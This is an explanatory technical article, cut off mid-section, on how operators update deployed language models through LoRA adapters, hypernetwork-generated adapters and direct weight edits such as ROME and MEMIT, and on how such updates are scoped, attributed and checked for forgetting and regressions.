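# Updating deployed AI models on fast timescales: how edits to weights are scoped, attributed and checked for regressions

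## What an update to a deployed model changes

An update to a deployed AI model changes the model's parameters after it has gone into service. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, and a large language model has billions of them. Training starts them at random values and adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the training data. The developer then normally freezes the parameters, tests the model and releases it. Until recently, the parameters would stay fixed for months, but some operators now update them several times a day. The smallest updates, called edits, aim to change a single specified behaviour or fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive.

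### Where the parameters sit

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A table with 4,096 numbers for each of 128,000 tokens has about 524 million parameters.

The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions by computing how relevant the earlier tokens are to each token and mixing in their content accordingly. The feed-forward part takes the vector at each position separately, multiplies it by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the original transformer design, a layer's attention matrices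 hold $4d^2$ parameters, where $d$ is the length of the vector, and its feed-forward matrices hold $8d^2$, or two thirds of the total.

Factual knowledge seems to be stored mostly in a model's feed-forward matrices. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), describes a common hypothesis that attention reads from the text in the context window, while the feed-forward matrices act like a store of keys and values. Under this hypothesis, when a pattern in the input vector matches a key, the matching value adds the associated content. The survey also notes exceptions to this division, so an operator cannot assume that a fact is stored in one place.

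Some models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks (the "experts") and a small network, the router, picks a few of them for each token. Some have memory layers, which look up a few entries in a large table of trained keys and values. Operators can also add new parameters after release, usually as a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small matrices whose product they add to a frozen weight matrix.

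Each of these changes moves the model's full list of parameters, $\theta$, to $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ has one entry for each parameter. Full fine-tuning gives a $\Delta$ with almost no zeros, while an edit to one matrix gives a $\Delta$ that is zero outside that matrix.

Writing an update as $\theta + \Delta$ is a little misleading, because an operator cannot always undo the update by subtracting $\Delta$. Suppose the operator makes one change, $\Delta_1$, to the original weights $\theta$, and then trains a second, $\Delta_2$, on top of it. Subtracting $\Delta_1$ leaves $\theta + \Delta_2$, a model that nobody has ever run. The effects of the two changes on behaviour need not add up as the parameters do, since a transformer is not a linear function of its weights.

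### How training produces the change

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs and the outputs they want, and the training procedure raises the probability of each wanted token. Suppose the developer wants the model to label an article about a new telescope "Business", and the model gives that label a probability of 0.05. The loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) is $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1.

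In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of learning from target texts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes fine-tuning as a per-token update, whereas reinforcement learning from feedback tunes whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

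The code editor Cursor, for example, has a Tab model that suggests the programmer's next change. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$. A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when it has at least a one-in-four chance of acceptance. The mathematics of the training method holds only for outputs sampled from the current model, so the old data are stale after each training step. Cursor then has to deploy the new checkpoint (a saved set of parameters) to users and collect more data before the next step.

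To compare a model before and after such training, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are two distributions over the possible outputs $y$. Suppose the original model gives the telescope article 0.90 for "Science" and 0.10 for "Business". An updated model with 0.85 and 0.15 is 0.011 nats away (the nat is the unit when the logarithm is natural), and one with 0.10 and 0.90 is 1.76 nats away. The measure compares probabilities rather than final answers, so a very small change can still flip the answer. If the original probabilities had been 0.51 and 0.49, swapping them would change the answer but move the model less than 0.001 nats.

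The best-known side effect of training is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. Researchers first saw it in tiny models more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer. It happens because many tasks share the same weights, so adjusting them for one task disturbs the others.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, this time only to tell even from odd, and its accuracy on clothing fell. Any even number counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the task had many equally good solutions. How much the network forgot depended almost entirely on its KL divergence from the original model on the new task ($R^2 = 0.96$), whichever training method they used. Reinforcement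 learning forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning because it tended to find solutions closer to the original model. But fine-tuning forgot less than reinforcement learning when they chose its labels to be as close as possible to the original model's predictions.

The same pattern appeared in a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use, though the fit was looser ($R^2 = 0.71$). Other measures, including the size of the weight change and the number of weights changed, did not consistently predict forgetting.

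How far this generalises is disputed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, although their objectives suggest the opposite. Fine-tuning amounts to minimising KL divergence in the direction that spreads probability over all the good outputs. Reinforcement learning minimises it in the direction that concentrates probability on some of them, which one would expect to be worse for old abilities. In the paper's simulations, reinforcement learning does cause more forgetting when the starting distribution has a single peak, but fine-tuning causes more when it has several, as a language model's arguably does.

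*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) disagrees more directly. It reports catastrophic forgetting under both methods and suggests that old benchmarks can hide the damage, because the model's original training may have included their questions. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested two language models and found that more KL divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. With only six data points per model and task, this is weak evidence. KL divergence looks like a useful warning sign, but relying on it instead of testing the old abilities would be risky.

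### Weights, prompts and external stores

An operator can also change what a system does without touching $\theta$, by rewriting its prompt or adding a document to a database it searches. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by where adaptation happens. A frozen system carries nothing over from one query to the next. An in-context system uses earlier turns in a conversation but loses them when the session ends. A storage-based system keeps its weights fixed but writes to an external store, such as a chatbot's memory, and reads from it in later sessions. A parameter-based system's weights change in response to experience. Products often combine several of these.

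A system's output for an input $x$ comes from a distribution $p(\cdot \mid z, x)$, where $z$ is the system's internal state. In a frozen system $z$ never changes, but in other systems part of $z$ can change, so the same question can get a different answer next week.

The definition of an update above is broader than Pacchiardi and colleagues' parameter-based level. They study systems that adapt continuously and by themselves, and exclude one-off fine-tuning and new versions from the provider. Cursor's practice falls in between, because user behaviour drives the change to the weights but the company decides when to release each checkpoint.

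Whether an update changes a document store or the model's weights matters most when something goes wrong. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This is right if the operator wants to keep everything else the model has learned, but too pessimistic if the operator has saved the previous weights and is willing to restore them and lose whatever the model has learned since.

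Some people think changing the weights may turn out to be unnecessary. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the view that a long enough context window could hold six months of experience on a job, so none of it would need to be written into the weights. One reason to change them for now is that an instruction in the prompt takes up room in every request, and the model may not always follow it. Zhang and colleagues recommend external memory first and small edits to the weights second, because details written into weights are hard to reverse and their side effects accumulate.

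### From months to hours

Jain wrote in September 2025 that most providers released a new model every few months, but Cursor was then taking 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a Tab checkpoint and collect data for the next step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, has since had new checkpoints as often as every five hours. A general-purpose model whose weights change while people use it, with no separate release, would be faster still, but that remains mostly a research topic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in January 2026 that it had not arrived at scale for frontier models.

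Fast updates leave less time to test. A test suite that takes a day to run cannot finish between releases that are five hours apart, and expert review takes even longer. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of changing a released model is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Over its life, a model collects benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and perhaps an external sign-off. Each of these refers to one specific set of weights, so strictly speaking, it no longer applies to the model once the weights change.

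The other problem is that updates overlap. If developers release a checkpoint every five hours, a complaint that takes a week to reach them may concern a model they have since replaced more than thirty times. Each of those checkpoints also started from weights that earlier ones had altered. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) studies a small case of this by writing twenty facts into a model one after another and testing the earlier facts after the later writes. It finds that varied training examples help a model use a new fact in unfamiliar questions more than repeating the same sentence does. Two operators who write in the same fact can therefore end up with models that differ in how well they use it.

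### A small request and what could go wrong with it

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) gives the example of an operator whose model sorts news articles by topic, among many other jobs. The operator wants the model to start filing science and technology stories under business, and wants nothing else to change. Much of the measured evidence on where updates act comes from this one preprint, and mainly from multiple-choice questions, so it deserves some caution.

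The incumbent is the model now in service, and the candidate is the updated model that the operator proposes to replace it with. The operator's first concern is scope, the set of inputs on which the update is supposed to change behaviour. Usama and Qadir set the scope as all of news-topic classification. Leakage is the share of inputs outside the scope on which the candidate makes a different decision from the incumbent. With that scope, a changed answer to a question about contract law counts towards leakage, even if the new answer is better.

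Suppose the same operator also corrected some medical facts and adjusted the model's tone that week, and customers start to report strange answers about contracts. Attribution is the problem of working out which change is responsible. There may be no single cause, since the updates can interact with each other and with the original training.

The operator also has to check for regressions, which are things the incumbent did acceptably and the candidate does worse. If the update moves a sports story into world news, that change is a regression but not leakage, because it lies inside the declared scope. Average scores can miss regressions. If ten correct answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become correct, accuracy doesn't change, but the users who depended on the first ten are worse off.

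How hard an update is to scope, attribute and check for regressions depends partly on which component the operator changes. The table compares components by the number of parameters an update touches. That number affects how much storage the update needs and how easy it is to remove, but it poorly predicts how much behaviour will change, as Shenfeld and colleagues found for forgetting.

| Component | What it stores | How much of the model an update touches | How to undo it |
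|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | A vector for each token or short run of tokens | Anything from one row to the whole table | Put the saved rows back |
| Attention matrices | How to move information between positions | One matrix, or all of them in full fine-tuning | Restore a saved copy |
| Feed-forward matrices | Probably most factual associations | One or a few matrices for an edit, all of them in full fine-tuning | Restore a saved copy; subtracting one old edit leaves an untested model |
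| Low-rank adapter | A correction to a frozen matrix | No original weights; at rank 16, it adds under 1% of the size of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Unload it, or restore the old matrix if the operator has merged the two |
| Memory layer | Trained keys and values | A few entries, if training is restricted to them | Put the old entries back |
| Router | Which experts, adapters or memories process an input | A very small share, though it can redirect any input | Restore the old router; parts trained since may depend on the new one |

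## Low-rank adapters

In a model with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), each adapted weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + sBA$$

If $W$ turns a vector of length $d_{\text{in}}$ into one of length $d_{\text{out}}$, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns. Training freezes $W$ and adjusts $A$ and $B$. In the standard set-up, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), $A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero. $BA$ is then zero, so the adapted model begins training identical to the base model.

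The number $r$ is the rank. The matrix $A$ reduces an input vector $x$ to $r$ numbers, which $B$ then turns into a correction to the output. At rank 1 the correction always lies along the same line, and only its size and sign depend on the input. At rank 16 it can be any mix of 16 directions.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 entries each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original number. Training them takes much less memory, because the training procedure stores extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that it also takes about a third less computation per pass. Adapters can still be large. At rank 256, an adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, adds 0.70 billion parameters.

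The scale $s$ sets the strength of the correction. It is usually $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is a constant the developer picks. Dividing by $r$ keeps the first training steps about the same size at every rank, so the same learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the parameters) works for most ranks. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared $\alpha = 8$ with $\alpha = 2r$. Both settings gave the same accuracy on the new task, but the models with $\alpha = 8$ forgot much more of their earlier training.

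### Two ways to serve an adapter

An operator can keep the adapter separate and compute $Wx + sB(Ax)$ for each input. In the example above, this adds 0.78% to the multiplications for that matrix. One server can then hold a single copy of the base model and many adapters, and process requests for different adapters in the same batch. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, note that if adapters are a tenth of the size, ten times as many can be kept in memory and in service at once. *Tina* (2025) describes using separate adapters to turn a model's step-by-step reasoning on and off without storing several full models.

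The alternative is to merge the adapter, which means computing $W + sBA$ once and storing the result in place of $W$. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but every request gets the update. The update is also harder to remove, because many models store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In that format, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1.0 gives 1.0 after rounding, and subtracting 0.003 again gives about 0.996. An operator who may want the old matrix back should save a copy of it.

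Rounding can also make the merged and separate versions of the same adapter give slightly different outputs. Morris and colleagues encountered this mismatch when they generated text with merged weights but computed the training updates with the separate adapter, and they had to add a correction to the training method.

Detaching a separate adapter restores the base model exactly, but while attached, the adapter can affect inputs unrelated to its training. Its correction is zero only for inputs where $BAx = 0$. With rank 16 and vectors of length 4,096, at least 4,080 of the 4,096 dimensions have no effect on the correction, but ordinary training does nothing to confine unrelated inputs to those dimensions. An adapter trained on medical questions will usually also alter the calculation for a question about contracts, and sometimes the answer. Usama and Qadir found that only about 7–36% of the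 decisions that their domain and policy adapters changed were inside the intended scope.

### Why an adapter needs its own base model

$A$ and $B$ correct one $W$ in one model. Training selected the directions that $A$ picks out for what they represent in that model's internal vectors. In another model of the same shape, the same directions may represent something else, and in a model with a different vector length, the matrices have the wrong dimensions.

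If a company serves 500 customer adapters on one base model and then fine-tunes the base, none of those adapters has been tested with the new weights. They may well keep working if the change was small, but the company can't know without retesting them. Merging one adapter into the base causes the same problem for all the others.

### How much an adapter can learn

Early results for LoRA were encouraging. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises them. The original LoRA paper found that adapters of rank 1 to 8 matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. A later comparison on more than 100 tasks, using a much smaller model, found that LoRA scored about 2 points below full fine-tuning on average.

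The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was larger on harder tasks. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. Full fine-tuning reached 26.3% on a set of programming problems, while the best adapter, at rank 256, reached 22.4%, about what full fine-tuning reached with a fifth of the data. The adapter kept more of the model's earlier abilities, averaging 61.7% on three tests of common sense and science, against 54.5% for full fine-tuning. For a time, people believed that LoRA generally learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning.

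The gap was much smaller when Biderman and colleagues used a dataset of about 73 million tokens of coding questions and answers. A rank-256 adapter scored 49.8% and full fine-tuning 49.7%, although rank 16 still fell well short. Thinking Machines Lab reported consistent results a year later, after testing adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searching for the best learning rate in each case. Adapters matched full fine-tuning when they were on all layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and the dataset did not exceed the adapter's capacity. An adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse than one of about the same size on the feed-forward matrices. LoRA's best learning rate was also about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a comparison that used one rate for both would be misleading. Large batch sizes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did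 not help.

In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the training supplies. If each attempt at a problem yields one bit (right or wrong), then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store that information. Supervised fine-tuning needs more capacity because every token of the target text supplies information.

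Morris and colleagues took this much further with a variant of LoRA that can train as few as one parameter. After they trained 13 parameters (26 bytes) by reinforcement learning on school-level maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on such problems. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. The gain on this test is unclear because the paper gives the starting score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The average over six maths tests, which is more informative, rose from 40.3% before training to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 55.2% with full training. As Morris and colleagues acknowledge, Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their original training. The 13 parameters may therefore mostly bring out an ability the model already had.

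*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. For each of four models trained by reinforcement learning, it trained a rank-32 adapter on the corresponding base model to copy the RL-trained model's output probabilities on just 100 problems. The adapters had under 0.5% as many parameters as the base models and matched the RL-trained models' accuracy on two maths tests. The adapters covered only the attention matrices, so following Thinking Machines Lab's advice to cover all layers is probably not strictly necessary for changes this simple.

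### Whether adapters forget less

Biderman and colleagues' other finding, that adapters forget less, has held up less well, though several newer experiments support it. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) took a model that matches images with text and trained it to classify satellite photographs. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy on the photographs and kept 41.2% of the model's earlier accuracy on everyday objects. LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train only a few parameters, and LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings.

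Many such comparisons are hard to interpret because the results also depend on the learning rate. In the satellite experiment, full fine-tuning kept 55.0% of the earlier accuracy at the lowest rate and 3.7% at the highest, so the choice of rate mattered about as much as the choice of method. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared checkpoints from a range of learning rates instead of only the one that learned most. In their experiments with GPT-2, a small older model, every LoRA checkpoint had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting on Llama 2 7B with maths data. When they kept only the rate at which each method learned most, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result.

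One condition is that full fine-tuning must use the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) as the model's original training. Operators who fine-tune someone else's model may not know which optimiser it was trained with.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) also found no benefit from LoRA over full fine-tuning when both had learned the same amount. On a medical dataset, full fine-tuning made a 1.5-billion-parameter model lose 46.5% of the answers it had previously got right, and LoRA at rank 16 made it lose 50.4%. On three other datasets, the methods were within about 1.5 points of each other. The adapters were on the attention matrices only, so these results don't reflect LoRA at its best.

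Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest why LoRA sometimes causes severe forgetting. Any matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusts the directions already in $W$, whereas LoRA often adds strong new ones, called "intruder dimensions", that are nearly perpendicular to all of them. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, they reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 0.3 of its original strength. Forgetting fell by a third, and accuracy on the new task fell by only 0.1%. Weakening ordinary directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed only the suspected cause.

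New directions in the weights may not fully explain forgetting. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, Sawada and Goyal (2026) measured how evenly an adapter spreads its change over the directions available to it. An adapter with rank 896 behaved as if its rank were about 361. They then added a term to the training loss that rewards an even spread. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly it predicts each token, so lower is better) was 14.65 with the term and 19.6 without it, and the model also fitted the new data slightly better with the term. Yet about 97% of the change lay along new directions, against 96% without the term. So new directions alone can't explain the difference in forgetting here, and how strongly a few of them dominate may matter more. Full fine-tuning of the same layers gave a Wikipedia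 perplexity of 16.56, but did better than the improved adapters on code and maths text.

LoRA still looks like the safer default for an operator with no time to try many learning rates. Full fine-tuning may well forget less than LoRA if the rate is chosen carefully.

### Adding adapters together

Suppose an operator has trained one adapter for medical questions and another for legal ones, and attaches both. Each matrix then computes

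$$(W + s_1B_1A_1 + s_2B_2A_2)\,x$$

A medical question now gets the medical correction plus whatever the legal adapter produces for the same vector. The medical adapter was trained without that extra term, so the combined behaviour can differ from either adapter's and from any average of the two.

A two-dimensional example shows how orthogonal-subspace methods are meant to reduce interference between adapters. Suppose two rank-1 adapters respond to the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The input $(1, 0)$ triggers the first at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.6. If the developer makes the second adapter perpendicular to the first, so that it responds to $(0, 1)$ instead, this input no longer triggers it. But the input $(0.7, 0.7)$ still triggers both. Perpendicular adapters therefore protect old behaviour only to the extent that old inputs lie along the first adapter's directions.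 A stricter method would make the new adapter perpendicular to the old input vectors themselves, which would require a sample of them.

Merging methods combine adapters after training, for example by averaging them. Averaging two adapters halves each one's correction, which may make it too weak to work. The developer also has to average the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$, because averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately produces cross terms such as $B_1A_2$, which pair one adapter's inputs with the other's outputs.

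Studies of training adapters one after another conflict. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on the first task but then lost earlier abilities faster, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that BERT, a similar model, forgot much less with LoRA, an average of 0.6% against 19.9% with full fine-tuning. However, LoRA's final average accuracy was only 59.5%, against 64.5% for full fine-tuning, so the LoRA model had partly avoided forgetting by learning less. The tests also differed in that Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained the model's final classification step for each task before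 measuring performance on that task. Neither result is strong evidence about large models that receive dozens of updates.

Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate instead of combining them. This avoids interference as long as each request uses only one adapter, but something, usually a router, then has to choose the right one.

### Adapters written by another network

All the adapters described so far are trained, which takes many steps and a set of examples. A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs another network's weights, can produce an adapter much faster. The operator trains the hypernetwork once, after which it takes in a text, such as a document, an instruction or a record of a user's conversations, and outputs $A$ and $B$ in a single forward pass.

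*DPPM* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) describes two earlier systems of this kind, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, which turn one piece of text into one adapter. This works for a single document but less well for a user whose history keeps growing, because adapters made from separate conversations do not combine automatically. Another system, RPMem, updates a single memory after each session, but later updates can weaken or erase earlier ones.

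DPPM (Dual-Path Parametric Memory) tries to avoid both problems. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in the first conversation, becomes vegetarian in the fifth and starts eating fish again in the ninth. The system has to remember the allergy and also track that the user started eating fish after becoming vegetarian. DPPM splits the conversation history into chronological segments, and a frozen encoder from Doc-to-LoRA turns each segment $t$ into a set of vectors. Let $q_t$ be one of these vectors.

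The first path takes a weighted average of the $q_t$ over all segments, with weights that depend on each segment's content. An early segment can count as much as a late one, but the order of the segments does not affect the average.

The second path goes through the segments in order and updates a table $S$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t\,\big[\beta_t \odot (q_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t)\big]^\top$$

Here $k_t$ is a key computed from the segment, and $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$ is the value the table holds for that key. The new information is the difference between $q_t$ and this stored value, and the gate $\beta_t$ sets how much of each entry to write ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry). A later segment with a similar key therefore revises the old content, while one with a very different key leaves it mostly intact.

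DPPM then blends the two results, and a frozen decoder turns the blend into $A$ and $B$ for each target matrix. Only the memory modules in the middle, which have 527,364 parameters, need training. Chen and colleagues trained a separate set of modules for each base model they used.

DPPM was tested on two benchmarks that check whether a model's answers suit a particular user. The scores below are percentages for Qwen3-4B.

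| Method | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 28.5 | 37.7 |
| Full history in the prompt | 33.0 | 45.3 |
| Mem0 (stores and retrieves text notes) | 30.5 | 75.5 |
| Doc-to-LoRA applied directly | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| RPMem | 45.7 | 82.5 |
| DPPM | 54.2 | 86.8 |
| Correct facts about the user supplied | 61.1 | 93.5 |

The comparison between DPPM and RPMem is fair because both use the same frozen encoder, and DPPM still did better when RPMem had as many parameters. DPPM's lead over text-based methods is harder to interpret. DPPM trained on examples from each benchmark, while putting the history in a prompt requires no such training, so part of its lead may come from practice with the type of question. A 4-billion-parameter model may also be poor at using a long prompt, and Chen and colleagues did not test DPPM on any model larger than 7 billion parameters. Applying Doc-to-LoRA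 directly did worse than giving the model no history, so a generated adapter can reduce performance.

DPPM's main practical gain is that it needs less memory while answering. With a history of about 139,000 tokens, it needed 7.8 GB of graphics memory, compared with 18.2 GB for a prompt-based system (counting 1,000 MiB as a gigabyte). The DPPM figure doesn't include producing the adapter.

Per-user adapters also make testing harder, because each user has different weights, which change whenever the operator adds to that user's history. The operator can test the generator on sample histories, but can hardly run a full test suite on each adapter before use, and some errors will be specific to one person. PersonaMem-v2 includes questions that test whether the model wrongly applies a fact about someone else, such as a friend's preference, to the user. RPMem answered 13.7% of these correctly and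 DPPM 50.2%.

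## Direct edits to existing weight matrices

In a direct edit, the operator calculates a change to one or a few of the model's existing matrices and writes it into them, instead of adding an adapter. The aim is usually to alter a single fact. The edited model has the same number of parameters and runs at the same speed as before. The edit is also quick. In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), writing 10,000 facts into a LLaMA model with the MEMIT method took about 3.6 hours, or 1.3 seconds per fact.

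### A matrix as a store of keys and values

Direct edits usually change $W$, the second of a layer's two feed-forward matrices. Editing methods treat the input vector to $W$ as a key, $k$, and the output vector as a value, $v = Wk$. In Llama 2 7B, each key has 11,008 numbers and each value has 4,096.

A matrix can store key-value pairs. If the keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1, then $W = v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top$ gives $Wk_1 = v_1$ and $Wk_2 = v_2$. If the keys overlap, so that $k_1^\top k_2 = 0.3$, then $Wk_1 = v_1 + 0.3v_2$, and looking up one fact brings in part of another. Llama 2 7B has room for at most 11,008 perpendicular keys but has to handle far more subjects, so an edit to one fact will nearly always disturb others a little. Editing methods differ mainly in how they limit this disturbance.

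### Writing one fact

Suppose an operator wants the model to complete "Acme is led by" with "Patel" instead of "Jones". ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), makes this edit in four steps.

1. **Choose a layer.** Causal tracing adds noise to the vectors for "Acme" until the model no longer answers "Jones". It then restores the original internal vector at one position and layer, and measures how much of the probability of "Jones" returns. Researchers average the results over many facts and pick a layer where restoring the vector helps most.
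2. **Compute the key.** The method runs the prompt with several different openings, records the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of "Acme", and averages these vectors to get $k_*$.
3. **Compute the target value.** With all the weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts the output of $W$ at that position until the model answers "Patel". This gives $v_*$.
4. **Solve for the change.** The method looks for a $\Delta$ with $(W + \Delta)k_* = v_*$ that disturbs the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

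Step 3 is difficult because, when the subject comes first, the model computes the subject's key before reading which property the sentence is about. The model therefore uses the same key for every question about Acme, so the new value has to include the new chief executive without losing the company's location or products. ROME adds a KL penalty to limit such losses.

The solution to step 4 is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

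Here $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over the keys that a large sample of ordinary text produces, so it shows which directions the model uses most. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ steers the change towards directions the model seldom uses. The change is one column times one row, like a rank-1 adapter merged into $W$. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use the trace this leaves to identify the edited layer.

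Researchers disagree about whether causal tracing finds the right place to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports that edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and generalised best in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were also strongest. It takes this as evidence that those layers store the facts. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing a fact gave almost no information about which layer was best to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing suggested the fact was not stored.

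These findings are compatible if the middle layers are a good place to edit on average, but tracing a particular fact helps little in choosing which layer to edit. An operator would then do better to try several layers on a few hundred test facts than to trace each new fact. A successful edit is also weak evidence about where the model stored the old fact, because a strong enough change in another layer may override it.

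### Writing many facts at once

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends ROME to a batch of facts and spreads the change over several layers. In each layer, it adds

$$\Delta = RK^\top(C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

- $K$ has one column for each new fact, containing its key.
- $R$ has one column for each new fact, containing the difference between the target value and the current output $Wk$.
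- $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over old keys, as in ROME, but multiplied by a weight that the operator chooses.
- $KK^\top$ is the same kind of matrix as $C$, computed from the new keys.

The formula comes from minimising $\|\Delta K - R\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top)$. The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second measures how much the edit changes the outputs for old keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta(C + KK^\top) = RK^\top$. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimise the same objective, except that ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT allows some error.

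A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every key comes out unchanged. The new fact has key $(1, 1)$ and target value $(3, 1)$, so $R$ is the column $(2, 0)$. Suppose old keys mostly use the first direction:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C + KK^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.11 & 0.95 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

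After the edit, the new key gives $(2.05, 1)$, so the edit makes about half of the intended change. The old key $(1, 0)$ gives $(1.11, 0)$, close to its old value. The output for the old key $(0, 1)$ changes much more, to $(0.95, 1)$, because $C$ gives that direction little weight. ROME would reach $(3, 1)$ exactly, but the old keys would give $(1.2, 0)$ and $(1.8, 1)$. Multiplying $C$ by a larger number protects the old keys better but weakens the edit.

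*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that MEMIT handled 100 times as many edits as other methods. When a batch mixed different kinds of fact, the results were close to the average of those for each kind on its own.

### Protecting earlier knowledge and earlier edits

*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a method of the same name that gives some old keys absolute protection. It finds the directions that the keys of preserved knowledge hardly use, and builds a matrix $P$ that removes everything else from a vector. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, give its update as

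$$\Delta = RK^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + KK^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

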